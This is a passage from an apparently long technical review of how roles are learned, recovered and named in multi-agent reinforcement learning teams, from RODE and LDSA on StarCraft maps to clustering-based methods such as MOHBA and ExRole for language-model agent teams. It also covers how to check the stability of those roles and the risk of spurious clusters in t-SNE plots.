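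In *LDSA*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) point to a different weakness. RODE's code contains hand-written rules that, under certain conditions, keep the four movement actions permanently available to some roles. When Yang and colleagues removed these rules, RODE learned poorly. They were testing it as a rival to their own method, but the problem is easy to understand, because a melee fighter whose role permits only attacks cannot walk up to an enemy. RODE's success therefore depended partly on someone knowing which actions most roles would need. The rules also make the roles harder to interpret, because a role that an observer would call "attack" may also permit moving.

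RODE policies can transfer to larger battles. Wang and colleagues trained a team on the corridor map and then tested its policies on unseen maps with more units. They first gathered samples on the new map to find which old actions each new action resembled. They then gave each new action the average of the similar old actions' vectors and added it to the matching roles. Without further policy training, a team three times as large won about half its battles. Replays on the project's website show 18 Zealots against 36 Zerglings. The team had tripled but the enemy had grown only by half, so each Zealot faced two Zerglings instead of four. The transfer still shows that the roles are not tied to particular agents, since 12 additional Zealots could take them up.

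### What the ablations show

Wang and colleagues removed parts of RODE on the three most difficult maps:

| Actions in each role's set | Action vectors used in selector and policies? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped by effect (full RODE) | Yes | Best |
| Grouped by effect | No | Close to full RODE |
| All actions | Yes | Clearly worse than with grouped sets |
| Random subset | Yes | No better than QMIX |
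| All actions | No | About the same as QMIX |

The last row keeps the two levels, with a selector that assigns roles and a policy for each role, but lets every role use every action. It performs about as well as QMIX, so having roles in the architecture does little by itself. Restricting each role to a random subset of actions doesn't help either, so the gain comes from grouping actions by their effects. Whether a retuned QMIX without roles could match that gain is a separate question.

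Wang and colleagues attribute this gain more to exploration than to division of labor. Early in training, agents act largely at random. An agent that picks randomly among four directions for five steps will on average end up where it started. If its role permits only north and east, every step takes it further toward the same side of the map, and it reaches places that a random walker rarely visits. This matters on corridor because the Zealots must learn to move to the edges of the map before fighting. Attacking at once is easier and brings some reward, but it loses the battle.

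Agents chose the two movement roles more often at first and less often as their tactics settled, which fits this explanation. A role can thus be very useful for learning a tactic and still explain little about the finished team. The ablations measure only how useful the roles are for learning, because they compare teams trained with different sets and do not test the effect of changing the roles of a team that has already learned to play.

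### What an action set tells a human reader

On the corridor map, the clustering produces three sets of actions: moving north or east, moving south or west, and attacking. The enemy Zerglings start to the north and east, so Wang and colleagues describe the first set as moving toward the enemy and the second as moving away. On another map, where the enemy has both Stalkers and Zealots, the clustering separates attacks on Stalkers from attacks on Zealots. These groups are easy to interpret, even though the encoder was not given unit types or directions.

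The evidence that the clusters recur is weaker. Wang and colleagues show clusters from one seed on each of two maps. They state that similar clusters appear on all maps and are robust across seeds, but give no statistic. Zhu and colleagues later found the same three groups on the corridor map with a different kind of encoder, and they also report without a statistic that the groups recur across seeds. Agreement between two independent research teams makes the claim more believable.

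RODE forms its sets of actions during the first 50,000 steps, when the agents have barely begun to learn, so the sets describe what the actions do in the game, not how the team divides its work. Even if every training run produced the same sets, the teams could use them differently. For example, one team could send out a decoy while another advanced in a line.

As in ACORM, the number of sets has to be chosen. Zeng and colleagues criticize RODE as highly sensitive to this number and replace k-means with a method that determines the number of groups automatically. Their method connects actions whose vectors are correlated and divides the resulting network into a hierarchy. It won more often than RODE and varied less between runs, but it also used a stronger mixing network. When they changed only the grouping method, on one map, the win rate was 98.1% with theirs and 96.1% with k-means. The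 clustering method therefore made little difference to winning on that map, although it determines how many roles an observer can name. Restarting k-means from ten starting points, as *ExRole* does, helps to avoid a poor grouping but does not help to choose the number of groups.

Names for the sets can also become wrong partway through a battle. Yang and colleagues observe that on the corridor map, Zerglings that survive the first clash pass through a narrow passage and wait in the bottom-left corner if no Zealot is in sight. A Zealot approaching from the upper right must then move south and west to attack, so it needs the role named "away from the enemy", even though that role's permitted actions have not changed. A name such as "attack Stalkers" is safer because its meaning does not depend on where the units are.

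Wang and colleagues' case study of one battle on corridor shows that a set of permitted actions doesn't specify an agent's job. All six Zealots begin in the same movement role, which takes them to the edges, where the Zerglings can't surround them. One Zealot draws most of the enemies away and dies, while its teammates fight the smaller group that remains. The survivors then alternate between attacking and retreating to draw out the other Zerglings a few at a time.

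The decoy has the most distinctive job in this account, but in the opening snapshot it has the same role as its five teammates. It differs from them at that point in its position and in how it uses the shared set of actions. An observer who relied on the role labels would report that all six agents were doing the same thing.

This case study numbers the roles inconsistently. In one passage the Zealots move to the edges in Role 2 and retreat in Role 0, and a later passage swaps the two. This is presumably a slip, but it shows that a role's permitted actions don't determine its purpose. Each role permits movement in two directions, so "spread out" and "retreat" sound equally plausible for either.

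### LDSA: learning the subtasks during training

Yang and colleagues designed LDSA to avoid RODE's fixed action sets. They point out that every subtask needs some actions, such as moving, and that an action's effect changes during a battle, so a short period of early training may not be enough to determine it. Goel and colleagues also argue that fixed action subsets prevent effective coordination.

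LDSA begins with numbered subtasks, usually four, that have no content. A network turns each number into a vector x_φ of 64 numbers, and a second network turns the vector into the weights of a policy. That policy can use every action. At each step, LDSA also condenses an agent's history into a vector x_τ, which Yang and colleagues call its ability, and compares it with the subtask vectors. The probability of choosing subtask i is

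p(φ_i) = exp(x_τ · x_φi) / Σ_j exp(x_τ · x_φj)

With the vectors from the RODE example, the dot products are again 0.5 and 0.8. During training, the agent would choose the first subtask with probability 0.43 and the second with probability 0.57. After training, it always chooses the more probable one. The term "ability" overstates what x_τ represents, which is a summary of what an agent has seen and done. Two identical Marines can have different "abilities" because one has just taken fire.

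Two additional losses shape the subtasks. One pushes their vectors apart by rewarding a large squared distance between each pair. The other discourages agents from constantly switching subtasks by penalizing the KL divergence between an agent's choice probabilities at one step and at the next. As with ROMA, well-separated subtasks and long spells in one subtask therefore result partly from the training losses.

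Across all 14 SMAC maps and five seeds, LDSA's median win rate averaged about seven percentage points higher than those of the methods Yang and colleagues compared it with: QMIX, ROMA, and RODE without its movement rules. The lead was at least 15 points on three super hard maps, including corridor, and close to zero on easy ones. Without its two additional losses, LDSA did worse than QMIX. Of its components, subtask selection contributed most, and performance fell sharply when agents chose subtasks at random. So it matters which agent gets which subtask and when, and this is better evidence of a useful division of labor than RODE's ablations provide.

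The subtasks themselves are less clear-cut. In one battle on corridor, LDSA gave the dead Zealots a separate subtask, much like ACORM's cluster of dead agents. Two other subtasks had nearly the same job, concentrating fire on one enemy, but one contained healthy agents and the other hurt agents. The loss had separated the vectors of these two subtasks without giving them different work. A reader could call them "attacker" and "wounded attacker" but would struggle to explain why the team needs both.

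LDSA's team also used decoys. It sacrificed two Zealots at the start to draw off most of the enemies, and later sent out its healthiest survivor to lure a few more. In a battle described by Zhu and colleagues, one Zealot moves north and draws away nearly half the Zerglings. Three methods that define roles differently have thus produced versions of the same tactic. Each group chose which battle to describe, so these examples don't show how often teams use decoys, but they do suggest that the tactic is a response to the map and doesn't depend on a particular role mechanism.

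### Choosing a design when the aim is explanation

Action sets are the better choice when the reader most needs to know what an agent cannot do, because anyone with the list of permitted actions can check. If a Zealot's set for the next five steps contains only moves north and east, it cannot do anything else during those steps. To say anything similar about a hidden variable such as a ROMA embedding, someone has to find out how the decoder uses its three numbers.

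A role's list of permitted actions tells a reader more when it is shorter. On the corridor map, the north-or-east role narrows 30 actions to two, while the attack role narrows them only to 24. Zhu and colleagues compared average set sizes on six maps and found that their own method produced smaller sets than RODE on the harder maps and similar ones on the simpler maps. They value small sets because agents learn faster with them.

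Hidden variables are better at tracking differences between agents that a list of permitted actions can't capture. In ROMA's battle between ten Marines and eleven, the roles came to reflect health, and healthy and wounded Marines may well need the same actions in different circumstances. RODE can express that difference only through how often each agent selects a role. However, any name we give a hidden variable is a hypothesis about a network. LDSA combines features of both approaches in a way that helps learning more than interpretation. Each agent has exactly one subtask at a time, so the log is clear, but because every subtask permits every action, the log records only which policy was running.

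Even when people name the roles at the start, nothing guarantees that the conventions agents learn will match the intended meanings, as Hong (2026) notes in *Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL*. Hong gave agents role labels of this kind and measured how agents in different roles used information about one another. Networks that exposed this flow of information made parts of the convention measurable, so a designer can at least look for a mismatch.

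The safest description of a team like the one on corridor separates what the agents were permitted to do from what they did. The role log can establish that a Zealot was limited to two directions for five steps, but only the recording can show that it drew most of the Zerglings away.

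## Recovering and naming roles from recorded behavior

A team trained with plain QMIX has no role embedding or role log, so an analyst can only work out who does what from recordings of the agents' behavior. The roles are clusters of behavior that the analyst finds in those recordings and names.

The analyst first chooses features that describe behavior, often compresses them into an embedding, and clusters the results. The analyst then chooses the number of clusters and names them. Different choices at any of these steps can produce different roles from the same recordings.

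### Choosing what to compare

Suppose an analyst describes each unit on the StarCraft map MMM2 by its average distance in front of the team, the damage it took and the number of shots it fired. The Marine that walks ahead will probably stand out. If the analyst adds remaining health, the main division may instead be between healthy and wounded units, as it was for ACORM. If no feature records the Medivac's position, no clustering method can identify a Marine that stays close to it.

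The units of measurement also affect the clusters, because k-means uses squared distances. If two Marines differ by 30 points of health and 3 units of position, their squared differences are 900 and 9, so health dominates the clustering. Analysts therefore usually rescale every feature to the same spread. They also have to choose whether to describe an agent's behavior over the whole battle or over short stretches of it. A Marine that attacks, retreats and attacks again may look average over the whole battle, but if each stretch is clustered separately, its attacks and its retreat would fall into different clusters.

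Some features already contain an interpretation. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four language-model agents short arithmetic tasks and a store for notes that the agents did not know they shared. They counted a "cross-agent read" whenever an agent read an entry last written by another agent. In one run, two agents with unrelated tasks both saved a result under the name "eighth_term", and the second overwrote the first. When the first agent looked up its own note, it found 77, remarked that the value was incorrect, and submitted its own answer of 52. This lookup still counts as a cross-agent read, so an analyst who clustered agents on this feature might find a group of "collaborators" who had only picked the same name for a note.

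### Choosing the number of groups

The silhouette score measures how well each item fits its cluster. For one trajectory, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A trajectory with a = 1 and b = 4 scores 0.75, and one with a = 3 and b = 4 scores 0.25. A negative score means that the trajectory lies closer to another cluster than to its own. The analyst averages the scores over all trajectories for each of several values of K and usually prefers the K with the highest average.

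This score needs at least two clusters, so it cannot show that a team has no distinct roles. Any clear gap also raises it, whatever the gap means, so separating dead agents from living ones would score very well. A useful check is to shuffle each feature separately among the trajectories, which destroys any real combinations of features, and then cluster again. If the shuffled data score about as high as the real data, the score is no evidence of roles.

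A second measure, the adjusted Rand index or ARI, compares two groupings of the same items. It looks at pairs. Suppose an analyst clusters six agents twice, with different random starting points:

| | Groups | Pairs in the same group |
|---|---|---|
| First clustering | A B, C D, E F | 3 |
| Second clustering | A B, C, D E F | 4 |

Six agents form 15 pairs. Two of these, A–B and E–F, share a group both times. If the group sizes were the same but the members were random, we would expect 3 × 4 / 15 = 0.8 such pairs. The index takes the average of the two pair counts, 3.5, as the maximum, and measures how far the result has moved from chance toward that maximum:

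ARI = (2 − 0.8) / (3.5 − 0.8) = 0.44

The unadjusted Rand index is the share of pairs that are grouped the same way in both clusterings. Two pairs are together in both and ten are apart in both, so the index is 12 out of 15, or 0.8. This overstates the agreement, because most pairs end up apart whenever the groups are small. Only agent D changed groups here, though, so in a small team a single agent can change the ARI a lot.

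An ARI means little unless we know what the analyst repeated. Clustering the same recordings again tests how much the clusters depend on the algorithm and its random starting points. It doesn't test whether similar clusters would appear in other battles, let alone in newly trained teams.

### MOHBA: behavior codes for the team and its members

Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Rewards*, use a network to learn the features. Their method, MOHBA, needs only recorded states and actions, not rewards or access to the agents' own networks.

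MOHBA gives each trajectory a joint code z for what the team did, and a local code z_i for what each agent i did. An encoder q reads the trajectory τ and produces the codes. A set of imitation policies π_i then tries to reproduce each agent's actions from the current state s and that agent's local code. Training maximizes

average of Σ log π_i(a_i | s, z_i) − β [ Σ_i D( q(z_i | τ) ‖ p(z_i | z) ) + D( q(z | τ) ‖ p(z) ) ]

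The first term is high when the imitation is good. The second, a KL divergence, keeps each local code close to what would be predicted from the joint code alone, so the two levels stay connected. The third keeps the joint codes close to a distribution p(z), which MOHBA also learns. β sets the weight of both penalties.

A small game shows why the joint level is useful. Two agents each choose region A or region B, and both earn a reward unless they both choose B. Over 50 training runs, each agent learned to go to A in some runs and to B in others. Sorting each agent separately would give two behaviors per agent, suggesting four kinds of team. The joint codes formed three clusters, which match the three rewarded combinations. Going to B therefore makes sense only when the partner goes to A, which a description of one agent alone would miss.

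The codes can also reveal differences in behavior that reward curves don't show. In another game, three agents each climb one of three hills. Omidshafiei and colleagues highlight two training runs with nearly the same total reward. One agent behaves the same way in both runs, while the other two choose different hills.

The clusters are tidy partly by design. Omidshafiei and colleagues chose a mixture of several bell curves for p(z) because it produces discernible clusters. Adding the second level, the local codes, made MOHBA much better at imitating the agents in the hill game, reducing the error from 6.9 to 1.3. It hardly tightened the clusters, though, as their average spread was 0.17 with local codes and 0.18 without.

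The comparison with human labels uses hide-and-seek, a game in which OpenAI had trained two hiders and two seekers in a space with movable boxes and ramps. OpenAI published saved copies of the agents from different stages of training, with descriptions by its experts. Omidshafiei and colleagues used four of these copies, labeled "running and chasing", "fort building", "ramp use" and "ramp defense". They recorded 100 trajectories from each, mixed them, and trained MOHBA on them without the labels. When they colored the resulting plot by label, the clusters matched the labels well. They judged this from the plot and gave no agreement score such as an ARI.

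The result is encouraging, but it tests something easier than naming. Each trajectory was labeled according to which saved copy of the agents produced it, and no expert watched the 400 recordings to decide which showed ramp defense. MOHBA could have separated the four copies by any consistent difference, including movement habits unrelated to ramps. The labels also describe whole matches, so the seekers' trajectories can be labeled "ramp defense" even though only hiders defend ramps.

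The distances between clusters revealed a similarity that a list of their four names would not have. "Fort building" and "ramp defense" were slightly closer together than "ramp use" and "ramp defense", although "ramp use" comes between them in training. Omidshafiei and colleagues suggest that the hiders have made themselves hard to find in both fort building and ramp defense.

### Fitting an organization chart to a trained team

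A more ambitious approach is to recover goals and duties as well. MOISE+, an organizational model that predates today's learned teams, describes multi-agent software by its roles, its missions (sets of goals), and what each role must or may do. *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) connects MOISE+ to trained teams. A designer can use the framework to impose roles during training, and an analysis method called TEMM infers roles and goals from recorded behavior afterwards.

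TEMM groups agents' histories with hierarchical clustering, which builds a tree by merging the most similar histories first. It defines a role by the longest sequence of observations and actions that a group's histories share. One role inherits from another if its shared sequence is contained in the other's. To find goals, TEMM uses k-means to group the situations that successful teams pass through. It may then pick out a point where their paths converge, such as a moment when every successful team has the ingredients in the pot. An obligation means that agents in a role pursue only one mission's goals during some period.

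TEMM also computes a score, called organizational fit, for how closely the agents' behavior matches the organization it inferred from that behavior. The experimenters computed this score in four environments, for teams trained freely and for teams trained under imposed roles such as chef, assistant and server. For teams with imposed roles, a consistency score measures how closely the inferred organization matches the imposed one.

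| Environment | Fit, trained freely | Fit, roles imposed | Consistency with imposed roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Overcooked-AI | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Warehouse Management | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Cyber-Defense | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

The higher scores are a reasonable check that the method can detect an organization when one exists. They are also close to what we should expect, because the imposed roles blocked any actions outside them. For example, an agent that can only chop and carry will have a history that looks like an assistant's.

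The scores for freely trained teams are harder to interpret. A fit of 0.48 could mean that the cooking team is half organized, or that any four agents walking around the same kitchen would score about 0.48. Scores for untrained agents, or for agents that all follow the same policy, would help show which is true.

The consistency scores have a different weakness, which is that the experimenters tuned the clustering settings by hand in environments where they had written the roles themselves. A stricter test would fix the settings in advance, or give the recordings to someone who doesn't know which roles were imposed.

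The paper warns that it would be misleading to treat every trained team as an organization, and it advises users to study the inferred roles and remove remaining "perturbations" by hand. Removing them by hand risks making a team look like an organization when it isn't one, because the user may delete whatever doesn't fit.

### ExRole: from clusters to instructions

In *ExRole*, Zhou Liu and colleagues apply the whole procedure to teams of language-model agents, then write the recovered roles into the agents' instructions. Three agents take turns, up to six in total, to answer a question that requires facts from several documents. On each turn, an agent either searches or gives the final answer, and may leave its teammates a short message.

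The roles come from 64 recorded trajectories, which Liu and colleagues divided into 323 records, one for each turn. Each record uses 30 numbers to describe an agent's behavior up to that turn, including how often it has searched, answered and sent messages, how often its searches found useful evidence, and how far the episode has progressed. A network compresses each record, and k-means groups the compressed records.

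The method therefore clusters turns rather than agents, and several of the 30 features record timing. If an agent searches early and answers late, its early turns could fall into one cluster and its late turns into another. Three agents with identical habits could thus produce a "searching" cluster and an "answering" cluster, which would reflect stages of the work rather than a division of labor.

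The number of roles depends partly on the size of the team. On MuSiQue, one of the two main question sets, Liu and colleagues fixed the number of clusters, K, at 3 because the team has three agents. Four or five clusters scored slightly better on geometry, and they call three a compact choice that suits the team, not the uniquely best one. On the other set, 2WikiMultiHopQA, they chose K using the average silhouette score plus 0.2 times the ARI between repeated clusterings. That gave four clusters, three of which became roles.

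They also ran the three-cluster procedure three times on the same 323 records. The ARI between runs ranged from 0.61 to 0.85, which they describe as moderate stability. That seems fair, but this is the easiest kind of stability to achieve because the runs used no new trajectories. Even so, many records must have changed groups between the two runs with an ARI of 0.61.

The names come from a fixed list: Researcher, Coordinator, Verifier and Analyst. A formula scores every cluster against every name. Frequent early, successful searches raise a cluster's score for "Researcher", and late answers backed by evidence raise its score for "Verifier". The method assigns the highest-scoring pair first, then removes that cluster and that name from consideration. Suppose one cluster scores 0.9 for "Researcher", while a second scores 0.8 for "Researcher" and 0.3 for "Analyst". The second becomes the Analyst,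 unless another cluster gets that name first, even though "Researcher" describes it far better.

The formula always gives a cluster one of the four names, even if none fits. A change in one cluster can also change another cluster's name. But the procedure is fully specified, so anyone can repeat it and get the same names from the same clusters.

Each name comes with a written instruction. Liu and colleagues give every agent one role for the whole episode and train the team further with reinforcement learning. They add turn credit, which credits each turn with the rewards that follow it. A variant called ExRole-Routed also gives each role its own share of the trainable weights, but this made a small and statistically unreliable difference.

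### What the tests of ExRole establish

The main results give the percentage of exactly correct answers on 200 questions from each set, so each question is worth half a percentage point. HotpotQA is a harder test, in which agents search an index of all of Wikipedia instead of a limited collection of documents.

| Team | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 16.5 | 36.5 | 27.0 |
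| Three agents, no roles | 20.0 | 38.0 | 33.5 |
| Hand-written roles | 13.0 | 31.5 | 33.0 |
| Random role prompts | 16.5 | 36.0 | 34.5 |
| Recovered roles, shuffled | 8.5 | 42.3 | 33.5 |
| Recovered roles (ExRole-Shared) | 31.5 | 49.0 | 30.0 |
| Recovered roles (ExRole-Routed) | 30.0 | 50.0 | 30.5 |

On MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, the recovered roles beat every control by a wide margin. Simply having roles does not explain this, because the team with a hand-written planner, solver and verifier did worse than the team without roles. That result is only weak evidence against hand-written roles in general, since it comes from one particular set of instructions. When the recovered roles were shuffled, the team did much worse on MuSiQue but still beat the team without roles on 2WikiMultiHopQA. On HotpotQA, the recovered roles beat only the single agent and fell behind the other four controls,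 which Liu and colleagues report as a limit of the method.

An ablation on MuSiQue casts doubt on how much of the gain comes from the roles. Liu and colleagues trained four versions of the team, each from the same single seed:

| | With turn credit | Without turn credit |
|---|---|---|
| With recovered roles | 30.0 | 29.5 |
| Without recovered roles | 26.5 | 29.0 |

Removing the roles alone lowered the score by 3.5 points, or seven questions. Removing both the roles and the turn credit lowered it by only one point, or two questions. Liu and colleagues take this to suggest that the two components complement each other. It could also mean that turn credit does harm when there are no roles. With one seed and 200 questions, much of the pattern could also be due to chance.

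The more important score is the 29.0 from a three-agent team with no recovered roles and no turn credit. The role-free three-agent team in the main comparison scored 20.0. Something other than roles must explain the gap, presumably a detail of how the two teams were trained. ExRole-Shared beat the role-free team in the main comparison by 11.5 points, so nine of those points can appear without any roles.

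In the strongest test of the roles themselves, Liu and colleagues took the finished teams and varied which agent had which role and the order in which the agents spoke. Three speaking orders, three role assignments and the two variants of ExRole made 18 conditions, with 200 episodes each. They then tried to predict each action from the agent's identity and the phase of the episode, and found that adding the agent's role as a predictor reduced the error on held-out data by about 19%. Agents in the Researcher role searched on 96.6% of their turns, Analysts on 85.8% and Verifiers on 61.3%. The differences in behavior between roles were 48 to 60 times as large as the differences between agents in the same role.

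Few methods for learning roles are tested with an intervention this thorough. It shows that changing the role changes the behavior, whichever agent holds it. But the three agents share the same language model and trained weights, and each receives its role as a written instruction. Moving the Verifier's instruction from agent 1 to agent 2 gives the same network nearly the same text, so it is unsurprising that the behavior moves too.

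The swaps therefore show that agents follow their instructions, but not that the original cluster was a natural kind, meaning a grouping that exists in the teams' behavior whether or not an analyst looks for it. A well-written instruction based on an arbitrary cluster could produce distinct and consistent behavior too. Language-model agents can be very sensitive to small changes in wording. When Abrahamsson and colleagues deleted one clause telling agents to check their workspace again before submitting, the number of runs in which one model made cross-agent reads fell from 50 out of 50 to 1 out of 50.

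*Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation* (2025) takes an older distinction from work on simulated creatures. Endogenous roles emerge as the creatures organize themselves, while the designer creates exogenous roles. Once ExRole turns an endogenous pattern into an exogenous role, new recordings of the team can't confirm the pattern, because the team has been told to produce it. The reward adds to the problem with a bonus for a well-supported decision by the verifier. To find out whether teams develop verifiers on their own, an analyst would have to look for the cluster in fresh recordings of teams that never received the instruction.

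Agents may behave as instructed without the instructions being the cause. *CoEvolve* (2026) gave three agents written personas and found that their later work broadly matched. The methodical agent was often involved in planning, and the skeptical one in diagnosing failures. The paper notes that this match does not show that the personas caused the pattern. ExRole's swaps do support a causal claim, though it is about the effect of the instructions.

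The swaps also raise a question about the name "Verifier". The order that worked best put the Verifier in the early phase, followed by the Researcher and then the Analyst, but there is little to verify early in an episode. The Verifier also spends most of its turns searching. It does search less than the other roles, so a name based on that difference would fit the measurements.

### Names for roles that nobody assigned

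*SwarmWorld* (2026), by Pal, Wang and Buehler, avoids the problem of instructions by giving agents none about roles. Hundreds of language-model agents start out identical in a simulated world, where they gather materials and build devices that remain for others to use. A simulator then tests the devices under unfamiliar disturbances with the agents removed. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the paper, reports that agents came to specialize as explorers, builders, maintainers and cultural brokers without being assigned these roles. Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), a reference entry on the study, adds that the agents changed roles as the society's technology matured.

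If identical agents come to do different things, the difference must come from their histories and surroundings, so this is better evidence of spontaneous division of labor than anything in ExRole. It doesn't establish what the agents' roles are, though. Envisioning lists explorers, builders, caretakers and coordinators, while the other account has maintainers and cultural brokers in place of the last two. "Caretaker" and "maintainer" mean nearly the same thing. But a cultural broker passes ideas between groups, while a coordinator organizes others' work, and an agent could easily do the first without the second. The two accounts agree on explorers and builders, whose names describe visible activity, and differ most where the name implies a social function.

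How the roles were identified therefore matters as much as the fact that they emerged. Both accounts establish that nobody assigned the roles, but neither gives the rule that made one agent a builder and another a broker. "Builder" could mean an agent that spends most of its actions on construction, or one that a reader of its messages would call a builder. Without such a rule, the role names can describe the society but can't be used as measurements of individual agents.

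*Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection* (2026) uses an explicit rule to assign roles in a simulated flock of creatures that live by grazing or by exchanging resources. A creature has the exchange role if its recent income from exchange exceeds both its income from grazing and its running costs. It has the grazing role if its recent income from grazing exceeds both its income from exchange and its running costs. Otherwise, it is labeled "suboptimal". Anyone with the data can check each label. Individuals switched roles while the proportions in the mature colony stayed roughly stable, a finding that depends on applying the same rule at every moment. The leftover category is also valuable, although "neither" would have been a more neutral name.

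When agents have job titles, an analyst can compare a title with behavior that was not used to assign it. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), a "CEO" agent learns to hire specialists for tasks such as building software, and gives some of them the title "Lead Engineer". The other specialists read the lead's record of work 15 times as often as a peer's and sent the lead 3.3 times as many messages as a peer. The lead was the most-contacted agent in 78% of teams. The title therefore matches a central position in the team, though the specialists may contact the lead because of its title. *Avalon-M1* also reports that organizations come to hire more reviewers, checkers and auditors, and interprets this as investment in peer review. This finding is based on titles, so an analyst would still have to check how much reviewing those agents did.

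### A safer way to name a cluster

The person who ran the clustering is badly placed to name the results. They know which features went in, they have probably seen the most striking examples, and they would like the clusters to make sense. A safer routine hands the naming to several people who know none of this:

1. Draw clips at random from each cluster, using recordings that played no part in forming it. Typical or striking examples make a cluster look more uniform than it is.
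2. Mix in some sham clusters, assembled from random clips. If people name these as confidently as the real ones, the names are worth little.
3. Ask each person, working alone, to write down what the agent does before seeing any list of names.
4. Then offer a list that includes "none of these", and let people use it as often as they like.
5. Give the winning names to a second group and ask them to pick out the matching clips. A name that doesn't let people find its cluster is a poor description.

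The third step should ask for actions rather than purposes, because people see purposes even in simple shapes moving around a screen. For example, "walks ahead of the others" is a safer answer than "protects the others".

Agreement between labelers needs a correction for chance, as agreement between clusterings does. The usual measure for two people is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

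where p_o is the share of clips on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each person calls 90% of the clips "attacker" and 10% "scout". By chance alone they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82% of clips. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is only 0.17. The same 85% would give a kappa of 0.70 if each person used the two labels equally often.

AI judges can make this practical for large collections, provided that people check a sample. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* studied discussions among seven language models that had no assigned roles. Two AI judges from different companies coded 13,786 messages for six kinds of behavior and agreed with an average kappa of 0.78. Human coding of 609 of those messages agreed with one of the judges at a kappa of 0.73. This agreement is good, but coding a single message for a specified behavior is easier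 than naming a whole cluster. Two models trained on much the same text may also share habits of description, as people who have played the same games do.

The labeling results belong next to the role's name. For the front Marine's cluster, an analyst might report that four of five labelers wrote some version of "moves ahead of the group", and that two of the five chose "decoy" from the list while three chose "none of these". Readers then know that the movement is easy to see and that only a minority of labelers called it a decoy.

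## Testing whether the same roles return when training is repeated

The next team trained on the same map may have no Marine that "moves ahead of the group", even if five labelers agree that the front Marine in the first team does. Papers that describe their roles as stable have repeated quite different things, and some of these tests are much easier to pass than others.

### Four kinds of stability

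| What the analyst repeats | What a good result supports | Published examples |
|---|---|---|
| The clustering, on the same recordings | The groups don't depend on the algorithm's random start | *ExRole*'s agreement between clusterings |
| The battles, with the same team | The team regularly behaves this way | The 100 matches that Omidshafiei and colleagues recorded from each saved hide-and-seek team |
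| The training, from a new seed | This task and training method tend to produce these roles | RODE's action groups, reported without a statistic; Hong's study of attention |
| The team size or the map | The roles don't depend on one setting | RODE's tripled team; Hong's teams of three and nine |

Results reported over several seeds don't always show whether the same roles return when training is repeated. The "cross-seed" agreement in *ExRole* comes from clustering the same records again, not from new training runs. In ROMA, Wang and colleagues used their five seeds for the win rates, not for the role plots. When a paper about roles reports several seeds, readers should check whether anyone compared the roles across training runs.

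With larger teams, too, the easier test is whether a small team's roles still work in a larger battle. They did when Wang and colleagues used RODE to triple a team's size. That result doesn't show whether a large team trained from scratch would arrive at the same roles, which is the harder test.

### Matching the roles of two teams

Suppose an analyst trains two teams and finds three clusters in each. Cluster 0 in one team may correspond to cluster 2 in the other, because k-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily. The analyst has to pair them up before comparing anything, for example by computing how similar their average behavior is:

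| | Team 2, cluster 0 | Team 2, cluster 1 | Team 2, cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1, cluster 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Team 1, cluster 1 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Team 1, cluster 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Pairing the most similar clusters first joins the two clusters numbered 0, which have a similarity of 0.90. That leaves team 1's cluster 1 with a partner at a similarity of 0.20, and the three similarities add up to 1.80. Pairing team 1's clusters 0, 1 and 2 with the other team's clusters 1, 0 and 2 gives 2.35, the highest total possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying all of them, and there are more than 3.6 million when each team has ten clusters.

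The algorithm pairs every cluster, even one that has no real counterpart, so the analyst should report the worst pair as well as the average. After Hungarian matching, *ExRole*'s role profiles had cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.97 between clusterings. A score of 0.80 is hard to judge without the scores for clusters that do not match. Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and it runs high when the numbers are mostly positive, as rates and counts are. For example, an agent with three searches and one answer has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to an agent with one search and three answers.

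The adjusted Rand index (ARI) cannot directly compare the clusters from two teams, because it requires two groupings of the same items and the teams produce different trajectories. One solution is to assign each of team 2's trajectories to the nearest of team 1's cluster centers, then compute the ARI between that grouping and team 2's own clusters.

Role embeddings are also hard to compare between runs. ROMA might place the Medivac at (1, 0, 0) and the Marines near (0, 0, 0) in one run, and the Medivac at (0, 1, 0) in the next. The role decoder learns along with the encoder, so it can adapt to a rotated or mirrored arrangement and produce the same behavior. The plots can therefore differ even when the teams play alike. Rotating or mirroring an embedding doesn't change the distances between agents, so distances are safer to compare than coordinates, though they can still change if one network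 stretches its embedding. Omidshafiei and colleagues avoided the problem by training one encoder on the recordings from all 50 runs, which put every team in the same space.

### Islands that are not in the data

R3DM's two-dimensional role plots are made with t-SNE, which can show separate clusters in data that has none. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016), Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson sampled 500 random points from a single bell-shaped distribution in 100 dimensions. They varied the perplexity, a setting that is roughly a guess at how many close neighbors each point has. The plot seemed to show dramatic clusters at a perplexity of 2, but the points were spread almost evenly at 30.

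They also showed that the size of an island means nothing and that the distance between islands may mean nothing. The perplexity should be smaller than the number of points, and typical values run from 5 to 50. A plot of ten agents at a single moment has ten points, so its perplexity has to be below ten, and meaningless clumps are most common at such low values.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, explain why no choice of settings fully removes the problem. To decide how strongly point i treats point j as a neighbor, t-SNE uses the squared distance d² between them:

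p(j | i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

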